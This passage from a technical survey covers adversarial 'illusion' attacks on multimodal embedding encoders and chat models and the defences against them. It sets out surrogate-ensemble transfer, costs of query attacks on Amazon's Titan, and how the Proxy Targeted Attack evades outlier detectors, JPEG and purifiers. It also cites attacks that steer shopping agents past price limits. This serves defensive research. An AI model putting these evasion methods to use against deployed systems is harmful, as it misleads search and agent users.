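As the previous section noted, an alignment of 0.26 fooled ImageBind's classifier almost every time but never made the target the top label for a generated picture. The competing labels start low, at about 0.09 for a random one. The image's own label usually scores higher, but the search pushes it down if the attacker includes it among the labels to avoid, and either way continues until the target wins. Zhang and colleagues stopped most searches as soon as the target won, to save queries, so the average of 0.26 reflects narrow wins.

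A generator draws what the whole embedding describes, rather than choosing the closest match from a list. At a cosine similarity of 0.26, only about 7% of the embedding's squared length (the square of the cosine) lies along the target's direction. The share for a real photograph of the target is only slightly higher, at 8%, but the rest of the photograph's embedding also describes what is pictured. The rest of an illusion's embedding can still describe the original picture, or nothing recognisable.

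When the searches stopped early, a separate classifier ranked the target among its top five labels for only 3% of the generated pictures. Letting every search use all 100,000 queries, about five times as many, raised the alignment to 0.37. The classifier then ranked the target first for 38% of the pictures and in the top five for 58%, compared with 64% and 92% for an attacker who had the weights. Generation began to work at an alignment of 0.37 in this experiment, but that is not a general threshold for other generators.

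### The attack on Amazon's Titan

Titan was a real test of attacking an encoder with hidden weights, because Zhang and colleagues knew nothing about its architecture or training data. Illusions made on the two OpenCLIP surrogates fooled its zero-shot classification in only 3% of cases. Square Attack, without surrogates, succeeded in 30%. The hybrid, which started the search from the transferred illusions, succeeded in 42% and used somewhat fewer queries.

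The idea behind the hybrid is that a failed transfer can still be a good start. Even when an illusion does not win on the hidden encoder, its embedding there tends to lie closer to the target than the original image's does, so the random search has less distance to cover. But the measured advantage is uncertain. The main Titan results come from 50 images, so the comparison is between 15 successes and 21, a gap that chance alone could produce. (The 3% for direct transfer would be one and a half images out of 50, so it presumably comes from a different count.)

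Amazon charged $0.00006 per image query, so the average cost per image was $1.26 for the query-only search and $1.08 for the hybrid. These averages probably exclude failed searches, because they would have been far above 21,000 queries if every failure had run to the 100,000-query limit, which would cost $6. If the averages cover only successes and the failures did run to the limit, a working illusion cost about $15 with the query-only search and $9 with the hybrid. That is still cheap for an attacker who needs only one image. Google's embedding interface cost $0.0025 per image query at the time, so a search of 18,000 queries would have cost $45.

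Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the hybrid's result: Amazon may have built Titan partly on CLIP, or the hybrid may work even between unrelated embedding spaces. The 3% rate for direct transfer counts against a close relationship between Titan and CLIP, since the same ensemble had reached 90% or more on models descended from CLIP. A different kind of attack gives some support to the second explanation. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), five classifiers trained on ImageNet helped guide a query attack on CLIP, even though CLIP was trained entirely differently. A surrogate may therefore help choose where to search even if illusions made on it rarely transfer.

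### Commercial interfaces in 2026

No published attack appears to have repeated the Titan experiment on a newer commercial multimodal embedding API, such as Gemini Embedding 2. This gap in the research is not evidence that the newer models would resist the attack. Titan is also still relevant. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) uses it as an example of a commercially deployed service, on the advice of an industry partner, though the paper tests ordinary changes to images, not attacks.

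The closest recent work has other aims. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) includes embeddings from Cohere and Google's Gemini, but its attacker tries to recover an image's meaning from its embedding. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) attacks several proprietary interfaces with altered text, but its one test across images and text used OpenCLIP, whose weights are public.

An interface may also help an attacker build a surrogate. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers used only the interface to train local copies of commercial text embedding models. The copies kept most of the originals' search performance. They handle only text, so this work doesn't establish whether illusions made on a copied image encoder would work on the original.

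### What chat models show about surrogate ensembles

There is much more recent evidence on transfer to multimodal chat models, which pass an image through an encoder and give the result to a language model. The attacker usually makes the image using public CLIP models and counts the attack as a success if the chat model describes the attacker's target. This test differs from embedding alignment, but it shows how much an attacker gains from additional surrogate models.

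Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered photographs to match unrelated target photographs and their captions, using three versions of CLIP and a budget of 16/255. A language model judged whether a chat model's descriptions of the altered image and the target image were similar. By that measure the attack succeeded 77% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, all of which have newer successors. On six of the ten, the number of surrogates had this effect:

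| Surrogates | Average success |
|---|---|
| One | 60% |
| Two | 70–75% |
| Three | 81% |
| Four | 82% |

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which tests images meant to make shopping agents ignore price limits, also found quickly diminishing returns from adding surrogates. Success rates on GPT-4o were 13% and 16% with single surrogates, 41% with two together, and 45% with four. Attackers have many surrogates to choose from, and the attack in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) uses 19 public CLIP-type models.

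How the attacker uses the surrogates matters at least as much as their number. With the same three surrogates, an older method reached only 36% on the ten commercial models, while Nie and colleagues reached 77%. Their method crops the images at random, switches off random parts of the surrogates during optimisation, and uses several late layers of each encoder instead of only the last. It also penalises disagreement between surrogates by subtracting a multiple of the variance of their cosines from the average. Cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 on two surrogates have the same average as 0.5 on both, but their variance is 0.16 instead of zero, so the method favours images that work moderately well on every surrogate.

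Halving the perturbation budget to 8/255 cut their average success on the six models from 81% to 48%, so the smaller budget may have lowered some of the transfer rates that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (August 2026), Shi, Yin and colleagues found almost no transfer between guard models, which screen requests to AI systems for unsafe content. They altered harmless images so that a guard model would reject them. The attack succeeded 76% to 86% of the time on the model the images were made for, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on the three others. Shi and colleagues attribute this to differences between the guards' image encoders.

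The two findings are compatible because the attackers had different goals. Shi and colleagues optimised each image against a single guard, with that guard's verdict included in the loss. They also considered low transfer an advantage, since a company attacking a rival's service would not want to disrupt its own. Nie and colleagues designed every part of their attack for transfer, and reached 60% even with a single surrogate. The guard-model result shows that images made for one model usually fail on others when the attacker doesn't try to make them transfer. It is weak evidence about how an attack using an ensemble would perform against the same guards.

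### When transfer works

A simple approximation shows what transfer requires. Let $s_i$ be the slope of the surrogate's cosine with respect to pixel value $i$, and $t_i$ the slope of the hidden encoder's cosine. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that the surrogate favours, the hidden encoder's cosine changes by about

$$\varepsilon\sum_i t_i\,\mathrm{sign}(s_i)=(2a-1)\,\varepsilon\sum_i|t_i|$$

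where $a$ is the share of the total $\sum_i|t_i|$ that comes from values whose slopes have the same sign in both models. At $a=1$ the attacker gains as much as with full access, and at $a=0.5$ nothing. Even at 0.55, the gain is only a tenth of the full amount. Averaging over surrogates helps because directions that only one model favours partly cancel out, while shared directions remain. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) gives a similar account, in which the parts of a gradient specific to the surrogate become unreliable on unlike targets.

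Researchers disagree more about what makes two models' gradients similar than about this mechanism. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) lists architecture, training objective, training data and later fine-tuning as reasons attacks overfit to a surrogate, but the experiments support some of these better than others.

Shared ancestry is the best-supported explanation for why illusions transfer. Every high-transfer pair in the 2023 table matches a CLIP model with a model built from CLIP. These pairs also share an architecture, so the table cannot separate the two causes. The final AudioCLIP checkpoint partly separates them, because it kept the architecture but resisted the illusions after further training. Ancestry therefore seems to help transfer only while the descendant stays close to its ancestor.

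Architecture affects how well attacks transfer between ordinary classifiers. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), attacks made on four convolutional networks succeeded at least 99% of the time on those networks but only 32% on a ViT. The rates were 65% and 68% on Swin and Visformer, two transformers that borrow ideas from convolutional networks. The evidence for multimodal encoders is more limited. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* reports success rates of 82% on a version of CLIP, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. All four are transformers, so sharing an architecture was evidently not enough to preserve the full effect, though the paper calls these figures only indicative.

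Two models can also be alike without sharing weights. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten small classifiers with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. Adversarial changes to the input images worked about as well on classifiers that weren't used to create them as on those that were, but changes to the classifiers' internal activations rarely transferred. Gupta and colleagues explain this by noting that two networks can compute the same function while arranging their internal representations differently.

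This applies to illusions only by analogy, but it helps show what two models must have in common for an illusion to transfer. If all of ImageBind's image and text embeddings were rotated together, every cosine would stay the same and every illusion would still work, but an attacker who copied a target vector from the old space into the new one would fail. Transfer therefore depends on whether both models match the same images to the same texts, including images with unnatural changes, and not on whether they use the same coordinates.

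The role of training data is the least certain, because none of these experiments varies only the data. This makes transfer to newer commercial models hard to predict. Gemini Embedding 2 was built from the Gemini language model rather than CLIP, which suggests that public CLIP models would be poor surrogates for it. But Nie and colleagues' images, made using only CLIP models, succeeded 81% of the time against the chat model Gemini 3.1.

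## Detecting and cleaning perturbed inputs

The operator of a search engine or chatbot can defend against illusions in three ways. A detector rejects suspicious inputs. Cleaning, also called purification, tries to remove the perturbation so that the system can still use the input. Hardening changes the encoder so that small changes to an input move its embedding less.

Many such defences stop illusions made without the defence in mind, because a perturbation depends on exact pixel values and a particular encoder. This is weak evidence of security, since attackers can read about a published defence and optimise against it. Surviving a serious attack of this kind, called an adaptive attack, is much stronger evidence.

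### Comparing an image with altered copies of itself

A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so its embedding should hardly change. The embedding of an illusion usually changes a lot. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a consistency test, which encodes an image and several altered copies and averages the cosine similarities between the image and the copies. They tried it on 100 ImageNet images with ImageBind and a budget of 16/255:

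| Type of copy | Unaltered image | Plain illusion | JPEG-resistant illusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Blur | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Random shift, rotation or scaling | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Colour change | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Mirror image | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Change of perspective | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The test easily separates plain illusions from clean images. The last column shows illusions that the attacker optimised to survive JPEG compression. The attacker did not optimise for blur or mirroring, but the similarities rose for every type of copy.

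Zhang and colleagues conclude that the test fails against attackers who know about it, because the scores of clean images and JPEG-resistant illusions overlap. The overlap is only partial, though. If the scores are normally distributed, with the reported standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.09, a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of clean images would still catch about 44% of the JPEG-resistant illusions. On AudioCLIP, mirroring alone separates the two groups well, with scores of 0.97 for clean images and 0.71 for JPEG-resistant illusions. But these illusions were not designed to pass the test, and an attacker who also included mirrored copies in the optimisation could probably close much of that gap.

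*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) describes a detector that compares an image's CLIP embedding with a fixed set of prompts, without making altered copies of the image. It uses the embedding because perturbations that people cannot see still shift it. The detector needs only a few sample images from the dataset and no knowledge of the attack. An attacker who learned the prompts could, in principle, include the image's similarities to those prompts in the attack's loss to try to evade detection.

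### Looking for outliers among embeddings

An illusion aimed at a text has an embedding close to text embeddings, where ordinary images rarely land because of the modality gap. Outlier detectors exploit this. They start with the embeddings of ordinary images and give each new embedding an anomaly score:

- The nearest-neighbour test measures the distance from the new embedding to its k-th closest ordinary one.
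- The local outlier factor compares how densely ordinary embeddings surround the new one with how densely they surround its neighbours. A lone point beside a tight cluster scores high.
- An isolation forest repeatedly splits the embeddings at random values of random coordinates. A point that ends up alone after only a few splits scores high.
- Principal component analysis finds the directions in which ordinary embeddings vary most, then measures how much of the new embedding lies outside them.

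Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran all four on LanguageBind, a model that aligns every other modality with text. They ranked each illusion among 100 ordinary images by its anomaly score. Plain illusions came first or almost first on every test, so a defender could reject nearly all of them at the cost of very few ordinary images. (Scanners for adversarial hubs use other signals, which a later section describes.)

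### The Proxy Targeted Attack

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues then designed an attack to evade these detectors and to keep working when a user rewords the query. Plain illusions often fail after such rewording.

Their figures for three common subjects on ImageBind imply that an illusion that perfectly matched a random caption would have an average cosine of about 0.44 with the subject's other captions. Matching the most central of 5,000 captions would raise this to about 0.52, and pointing in the captions' mean direction would raise it to about 0.66. No single caption lies exactly in that direction, so the attacker has to target many captions at once.

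The Proxy Targeted Attack does this with two sets of examples, called proxies. The text proxies $y_1,\dots,y_K$ are possible wordings of the target, and the image proxies $x_1,\dots,x_M$ are ordinary pictures of the same subject. With $v=f(x+\delta)$ as the embedding of the altered image, the attacker minimises

$$1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\cos\big(v,g(y_j)\big)+\frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|v-f(x_i)\|$$

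The cosine term moves the embedding towards the texts, while the distance term keeps it near those of ordinary images. A larger α makes the altered image look more normal to a detector but match the texts less well. For search, the attack used 50 captions containing a keyword, 20 images paired with those captions, and α = 0.4. For classification, it used 10 prompts, 25 images of the class, and α = 1.

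The table gives the average anomaly ranks on LanguageBind, where 1% means the most unusual embedding of all and 50% would be typical:

| Detector | Plain illusion, classification | Proxy attack, classification | Plain illusion, search | Proxy attack, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1.0% | 35.6% | 1.0% | 9.3% |
| Local outlier factor | 1.0% | 21.8% | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| Isolation forest | 1.0% | 71.3% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
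| Principal components | 1.0% | 28.7% | 1.1% | 6.2% |

The altered images looked fairly ordinary in classification but still stood out in search, where a defender might catch many of them by rejecting the most unusual 10% of uploads. This would be a serious drawback for a shop or photo library whose users are mostly honest, because many legitimate uploads would be rejected too.

The success rates below follow a similar pattern. They are averages over three models (ImageBind, LanguageBind and One-PEACE) and two datasets, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and test wordings that the attacker had not used. When a detector is used, an attack counts as a success only if the image also escapes detection.

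| | Classification, no detector | Classification, detector | Search (R@1), no detector | Search (R@1), detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain illusion | 93% | 20% | 46% | 15% |
| Proxy Targeted Attack | 98% | 84% | 78% | 62% |

The attacker set α to zero when there was no detector, so the two columns for each task come from different altered images. The detector's cut-off depended on the number of altered images, which a real defender would not know. That probably helped the defence, but the attack still succeeded most of the time.

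In searches of MSCOCO photographs with the detector running, the attack ranked first for 65% of queries on LanguageBind, 50% on ImageBind and 28% on One-PEACE. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute One-PEACE's lower figure to its embeddings, which are more spread out within each subject. The attack also works on sounds. With a budget of 0.01, altered recordings ranked first in 65% of searches without a detector and 48% with one, whereas plain illusions almost never ranked first.

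An attacker needs only a rough idea of what people will search for. On ImageBind, an attacker who knew only that the query would contain "boat" got an altered image ranked first 70% of the time, compared with 12.5% for plain illusions. Because each altered image matches many queries, a few can damage a whole search engine. When altered images made up 1% of an MSCOCO gallery, ImageBind returned the right photograph first for 20% of queries, down from 41%. The same proportion of plain illusions lowered it only to 37%.

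In most of these tests, the proxies and the test queries came from the same dataset. When the captions came from another dataset, Flickr30k, the attack's R@1 on ImageBind fell from 56% to 44% without a detector and from 28% to 27% with one. So the attack is only somewhat less effective when the attacker has to guess how users write.

### The trade-off between matching texts and looking normal

A theorem in the same paper relates the attacker's trade-off to the modality gap. Suppose the attacker wants an embedding $v$ with a small average squared distance to the texts on a subject. The detector accepts $v$ only if the average squared distance from $v$ to ordinary images of that subject is at most β. Let $m_T$ and $m_I$ be the mean embeddings of the texts and images, $s_T$ and $s_I$ their spreads, and $d=\|m_T-m_I\|$ the size of the modality gap for this subject.

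The identity for average squared distances from the first section turns the problem into

$$\text{minimise}\;\;\|v-m_T\|^2+s_T\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|v-m_I\|^2\le\beta-s_I$$

The condition keeps $v$ inside a ball around the image mean with radius $r=\sqrt{\beta-s_I}$. If the text mean lies inside the ball, the attacker chooses the text mean. If it lies outside, the best choice is the point on the ball's surface closest to the text mean, which leaves a distance of $d-r$. The smallest possible average squared distance to the texts is therefore

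$$\big(\max\{d-r,\,0\}\big)^2+s_T$$

A larger modality gap makes it harder to match many wordings and look normal at once. A more tolerant detector makes it easier.

Suppose, for example, that the gap is 0.8 and both spreads are 0.3. Two random ordinary images have an average squared distance of twice the spread, or 0.6, so a detector that accepts the average ordinary image needs a β of at least 0.6. The radius is then √0.3, or about 0.55, and the attacker can get within an average squared distance of about 0.36 of the texts, compared with 0.64 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.24 for ordinary images of the subject. The attacker gets closer by moving the full radius towards the texts, while ordinary images scatter around their mean in many directions.

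The theorem assumes that the attacker can choose any vector, but in practice the embedding has to come from a slightly altered image. If all embeddings have length 1, the attacker usually can't reach the best point, because the two means and the points between them have lengths below 1. The theorem also assumes that the attacker knows β and both means, although the actual attack estimates the means from proxies and sets α by hand.

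The assumed detector is also simpler than the four real ones. It relates directly to the nearest-neighbour test. If the average squared distance from $v$ to $n$ ordinary embeddings is $D$, then the squared distance to the k-th nearest is at most $nD/(n-k+1)$, since at least $n-k+1$ of them are at least that far away. Principal component analysis also has an upper bound, but it might still detect a move towards the texts if ordinary images vary little in that direction. For the local outlier factor and the isolation forest, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues offer only an intuition and the measured ranks. The theorem therefore explains why the trade-off exists but cannot be used to predict how often a given detector will fail.

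### Compressing images before encoding

JPEG compression is the simplest way to clean an image. It rounds off fine detail that people barely notice, which removes much of a faint perturbation. When Zhang and colleagues compressed illusions before encoding them, the attack's success rate in zero-shot classification fell from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and from 100% to 27% on AudioCLIP.

They then made the attacker adaptive. JPEG's rounding step gives projected gradient descent almost no usable gradient, because a tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. They therefore replaced JPEG with a smooth approximation during optimisation and tested the finished illusions on real JPEG. Success rose again to 88% on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP. Without compression, the same images succeeded in 72% and 98% of cases respectively, so the attacker does not need to know whether a system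 compresses its inputs.

JPEG compression still reduced how closely the illusions matched their targets. On ImageBind, JPEG-resistant illusions had an average alignment of 0.40 with their targets after compression, compared with 0.77 for plain illusions without compression. JPEG may protect generators better than classifiers, since generators need a closer match, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that.

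The Proxy Targeted Attack also still works after simple transformations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues included these transformations in the optimisation and tested searches on LanguageBind. The altered images ranked first for 89% of the queries after blurring, 63% after random shifts and rotations, and 52% after JPEG compression. Plain illusions ranked first for 10% to 12%.

### Cleaning with a generative model

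Generative models can remove a perturbation more selectively. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and generates a new image from it. Because it learned from natural images, it tends to reproduce the subject and lose the perturbation. It also adds randomness to the code, so each run gives a slightly different image.

Akbarian and colleagues draw ten cleaned versions of each input from a VAE. In their main test, BindDiffusion generated a picture from the ImageBind embedding of each version, a classifier labelled the ten pictures, and the most common label won. They used a ready-made VAE without further training and compared it with several other methods. The table gives the share of results with the correct or the attacker's label:

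| Cleaning method | Unaltered input, correct label | Illusion, correct label | Illusion, attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0% | 62% |
| Mirroring | 45% | 17% | 0% |
| JPEG | 37% | 25% | 0% |
| Random shift, rotation or scaling | 36% | 32% | 0% |
| VAE, one sample | 43% | 22% | 0% |
| Diffusion model, one sample | 39% | 25% | 0% |
| Diffusion model, ten samples | 45% | 34% | 0% |
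| VAE, ten samples | 46% | 43% | 0% |

With ten VAE samples, the system labelled illusions correctly about as often as it did clean inputs without a defence. Every method in the table, even mirroring, stopped these ready-made illusions, so the ten-sample method stood out only in restoring the right label. Much of that gain came from the vote across samples, since a single VAE sample did worse than a random shift. Akbarian and colleagues did not test the simple transformations with voting, so how much the VAE itself contributed is uncertain.

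Voting suits a classifier, but a search engine or image generator would need another way to combine ten results. Akbarian and colleagues report that the VAE adds 0.3 seconds to the 18 seconds the rest of the system takes. The 0.3-second figure seems to leave out the time needed to run the encoder and generator on all ten versions.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the method faced an adaptive attacker. Its discussion of related work describes an attacker who cannot optimise through the VAE, but its section on attack cost reports an experiment in which the attacker did so for up to 3,000 rounds. None of these attacks reached the required cosine of 0.8 with the target, and most stayed below 0.19. Without the VAE, attacks generally reached 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 rounds. The 0.8 threshold was strict, since undefended attacks had first fooled the generator at an average cosine of 0.52,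 but most attacks through the VAE fell far short of 0.52 too.

This is some evidence of real protection, but the test was limited. Akbarian and colleagues attribute the attacks' failures partly to the VAE disrupting the gradient. Attackers commonly get around this by replacing the disruptive step with a simpler one when computing the gradient, or by averaging the gradient over many random runs. Akbarian and colleagues do not report trying either method.

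A test of a different purifier suggests that these remedies matter. DiffPure, a strong generative purifier, adds random noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step, which should also remove the perturbation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attacked DiffPure on LanguageBind using both remedies. The Proxy Targeted Attack succeeded in 68% of classifications and 72% of searches, compared with about 10% for plain illusions. They give no results without the remedies, so it is unclear how much the remedies helped the attacker.

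Newer diffusion methods damage clean images less. In *CODEFEND* (2025), Zhu, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned an image-editing model on pairs of attacked and clean images, with the instruction to remove adversarial noise. On one set of targeted attacks against the vision-language model BLIP-2, both DiffPure and the new purifier cut attack success from 100% to 0%. Accuracy on questions about the images was 31% without a defence, 47% with DiffPure and 63% with the new purifier. On clean images, DiffPure lowered a caption-quality score by 10% to 17%, and the new purifier by 4% to 6%. Zhu and colleagues tested unfamiliar attacks too, but no attacker who optimised through the purifier. (People can also use purifiers to strip protective perturbations from photographs, as a later section explains.)

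### Compression and purification for sound

Audio compression, like JPEG, worked as a defence until attackers found a way around it. Earlier researchers found that MP3 and similar formats removed perturbations aimed at speech systems, and one group called neural audio compressors the most effective defence. But compression discards only detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) got around compression by optimising the perturbation in the encoded representation of a neural compressor, EnCodec, rather than in the sound wave.

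During optimisation, they also passed the sound through another format, Opus, at random bitrates between 16 and 128 kilobits per second. They ran the real Opus software to compute the loss, but computed the gradient as if Opus left the sound unchanged. An attack counted as a success if the language model's answer contained a phrase the attacker had chosen.

On average, 85.5% of the attacks survived Opus at moderate bitrates, compared with at most 26% of perturbations of the sound wave, even when the attacker trained those against the same compression. The attacks also succeeded up to 100% of the time on MP3 and 84% on AAC, two formats the attacker had not used. Without the random bitrates, however, success fell to zero at 32 kilobits per second and below.

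Roh and colleagues attacked language models that accept sound, not joint embedding spaces, and had full access to the models' weights. Their results still raise the question of whether an attacker's changes to an image might survive VAE cleaning better if made in the VAE's latent code rather than in the pixels. Akbarian and colleagues tested an attacker who changed pixels and optimised through the VAE, but not one who changed the latent code.

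Diffusion purification has also been applied to audio. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists AudioPure, which uses diffusion models to restore recordings for speech recognisers. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that most work on such methods concerns speech recognition. It describes the central difficulty as choosing how strongly to clean, because weak cleaning can leave the perturbation effective and strong cleaning can destroy details the system needs. It proposes adjusting the strength for each recording.

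*SoundBreak* (2026) suggests that systems receiving both sound and video could check whether the two match, but leaves this defence to future work. Its attacks on sound encoders succeeded up to 96% of the time without changing the video, so a mismatch could reveal them.

### Guarantees for encoders

A developer could try to build an encoder whose embeddings small changes to an input barely affect, instead of cleaning each input. The strongest kind of encoder would have a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that any two inputs within some distance δ of each other have embeddings within some distance γ.

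Zhang and colleagues argue that no choice of δ can work. If δ is too small, an attacker can make a slightly larger change that people still overlook. If it is too large, the encoder has to give nearly the same embedding to images with different meanings. In their example, one altered version of an image has a pixel change larger than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and still looks like the original. Another version has only changes smaller than 0.3 but shows something visibly different. δ would have to be above 0.3 to cover the first version and below 0.3 to exclude the second.

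The images show that the largest pixel change is a poor measure of meaning, but a guarantee covering changes of up to 16/255 (about 0.06) could still be useful. It would stop the illusions used in most experiments, which stay within that limit, though larger illusions would remain possible. The danger of treating different images as the same seems small at that size, since a classifier that does not use ImageBind still recognised most images altered by that much.

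A more practical obstacle is that the guarantee would have to be very tight. In ImageBind, the average photograph is 73 degrees from its own label and 85 degrees from a random one. Moving an embedding by one degree can bring it one degree closer to the wrong label and one degree farther from the right one, so a limit on movement could rule out a switch between those two labels only if it kept the embedding within about 6 degrees of its starting point. Ordinary JPEG compression already moves ImageBind's embeddings by about 29 degrees. Most of that movement is harmless because it does not lead towards a wrong label, but a general limit on distance applies to movement in every direction.

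Existing certificates do not fill the gap because researchers designed them for classifiers with a fixed task. Zhang and colleagues reported that they knew of no joint embedding model that used one.

### Adversarially trained encoders

Adversarial training gives up the guarantee and aims for better results in practice. During training, the developer attacks the encoder, then adjusts its weights so that the attacked images get the right embeddings. According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), TeCoA (2023) was the first method to do this for CLIP's zero-shot abilities. TeCoA uses class labels to define the right answer. A later method, FARE, needs no labels and trains the encoder to keep an attacked image's embedding close to the clean image's.

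Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested illusions against a version of CLIP that they had hardened with TeCoA:

| Budget | Plain illusion, ImageNet classification | Proxy attack, ImageNet classification | Plain illusion, MSCOCO search (R@1) | Proxy attack, MSCOCO search (R@1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 11% | 14% | 4% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 45% | 52% | 11% | 24% |
| 32/255 | 69% | 74% | 23% | 64% |

Hardening stopped most attacks at a perturbation budget of 8/255, at which the Proxy Targeted Attack usually succeeds on ordinary encoders. Attackers could restore much of their success rate with larger perturbations, but these are also easier to see.

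The protection costs accuracy on clean images. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models that use either the original CLIP encoder or one hardened with FARE:

| Task and encoder | Clean | Attacked, 4/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning (COCO), original CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Captioning (COCO), FARE | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 |
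| Questions about text in images (TextVQA), original CLIP | 42.9 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Questions about text in images (TextVQA), FARE | 31.0 | 15.5 | 11.1 |

Under perturbations of 4/255, FARE kept more than half of its clean captioning score, while the original encoder lost nearly 90%. On clean images, FARE scored 10% lower than the original in captioning and 28% lower on questions about text. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that adversarial training would significantly reduce accuracy, and they seem to have been right for tasks that depend on fine detail.

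Recent work tries to reduce this damage. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) attributes part of it to hardening CLIP with a classification dataset, which differs greatly from its original training, and proposes following the original procedure more closely. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* uses richer descriptions of each class, so that the attacks made during training depend less on a single wording. Results at small perturbation budgets can overstate how well a method defends against illusions. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) evaluates its method on 15 datasets and includes larger budgets, but its basic test uses only 1/255, a sixteenth of the usual budget for illusions.

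For models with more modalities, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, looked for a method that needs less computation. In their tests, attacks that aim only to cause errors, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, reduced ImageBind's accuracy from 73% to 3% on ImageNet photographs and from 57% to 7% on ESC-50, a set of sound recordings. They left the encoders unchanged and added a small network for each modality, called a projection head, to correct its embeddings. Training these heads on attacked examples raised accuracy under attack by up to 47.3% at 4/255, while training less than 1% of the parameters and losing little or no accuracy on clean inputs.

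A head added to an unchanged encoder receives only the embedding. If an attacker gives a photograph of a dog nearly the same embedding as a real photograph of a church, the head has to treat the two alike. CrossFire already aims for the embedding of a picture of the target, so it is a natural way to attack such a system. To stop it, the developer would have to change the encoder or clean the image before encoding.

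## Why some items appear in too many search results

Search engines that rank items by their embeddings return some items far too often, even without an attack. A photograph of a street might appear in searches for "traffic", "loneliness" and "tax return". Researchers call such items hubs and the tendency hubness. An attacker can exploit this tendency by altering an item to make it a hub, as the next section describes.

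### Counting how often an item comes up

The standard measure is an item's k-occurrence, $N_k(x)$, which is the number of queries that have $x$ among their k nearest items. It comes from *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010), whose experiments used every point in a dataset as a query for the others. In a search engine, the queries are separate from the gallery.

Each query returns exactly k results, so the average number of times an item appears does not depend on the encoder. If 1,000 queries each return ten results from a gallery of 5,000 photographs, the average photograph appears twice. Every extra appearance of a hub therefore takes a place from another item. Items that rarely appear are called antihubs, and a user may never find them.

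Because the average is fixed, hubness shows up in the shape of the distribution. Radovanović and colleagues measure it by skewness:

$$S_{N_k}=\frac{E\big[(N_k-\mu)^3\big]}{\sigma^3}$$

Here μ is the mean of the counts and σ is their standard deviation. Five items with counts of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 have a skewness of 0. Counts of 0, 1, 1, 1 and 7 have the same mean but a skewness of about 1.4, because cubing makes the one large deviation far outweigh the others. *Class imbalance and the curse of minority hubs* (Tomašev and Mladenić, 2013) follows a common convention for labeling individual items, which counts an item as a hub if its count is more than two standard deviations above the mean.

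Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 random points and computed the skewness of $N_5$, using ordinary (Euclidean) distance:

| Dimensions | Gaussian points | Points spread evenly in a cube |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 2.06 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 19.21 | 5.45 |

These points have no content at all, so nothing about their meaning can explain why some of them are so popular.

### Good and bad hubs

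A high count can be correct. In a gallery of holiday pictures, a clear photograph of a beach should appear for hundreds of queries about beaches. Radovanović and colleagues therefore count good and bad occurrences separately. An occurrence is good if the item and the query have the same label and bad if their labels differ. An item with many bad occurrences is a bad hub.

Across 50 real datasets, the total share of bad occurrences had almost no correlation with the number of dimensions (−0.05) or with skewness (−0.08). It depended mainly on how often points with different labels fell into the same cluster (correlation 0.85). High dimension doesn't seem to create more errors overall. But in datasets with more effective dimensions, an item's bad occurrences followed its total occurrences more closely, so a few popular items accounted for more of the errors.

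Search data rarely come with such labels, so Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NeighborRetr*, treated an image as relevant to a query if the image's own caption was very similar to the query. They then counted how often each image appeared in CLIP's top 15 results. A few images had extremely high counts, and many almost never appeared. The relevant results came mostly from images with lower counts, so CLIP's biggest hubs were largely bad ones.

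### Why central points become hubs

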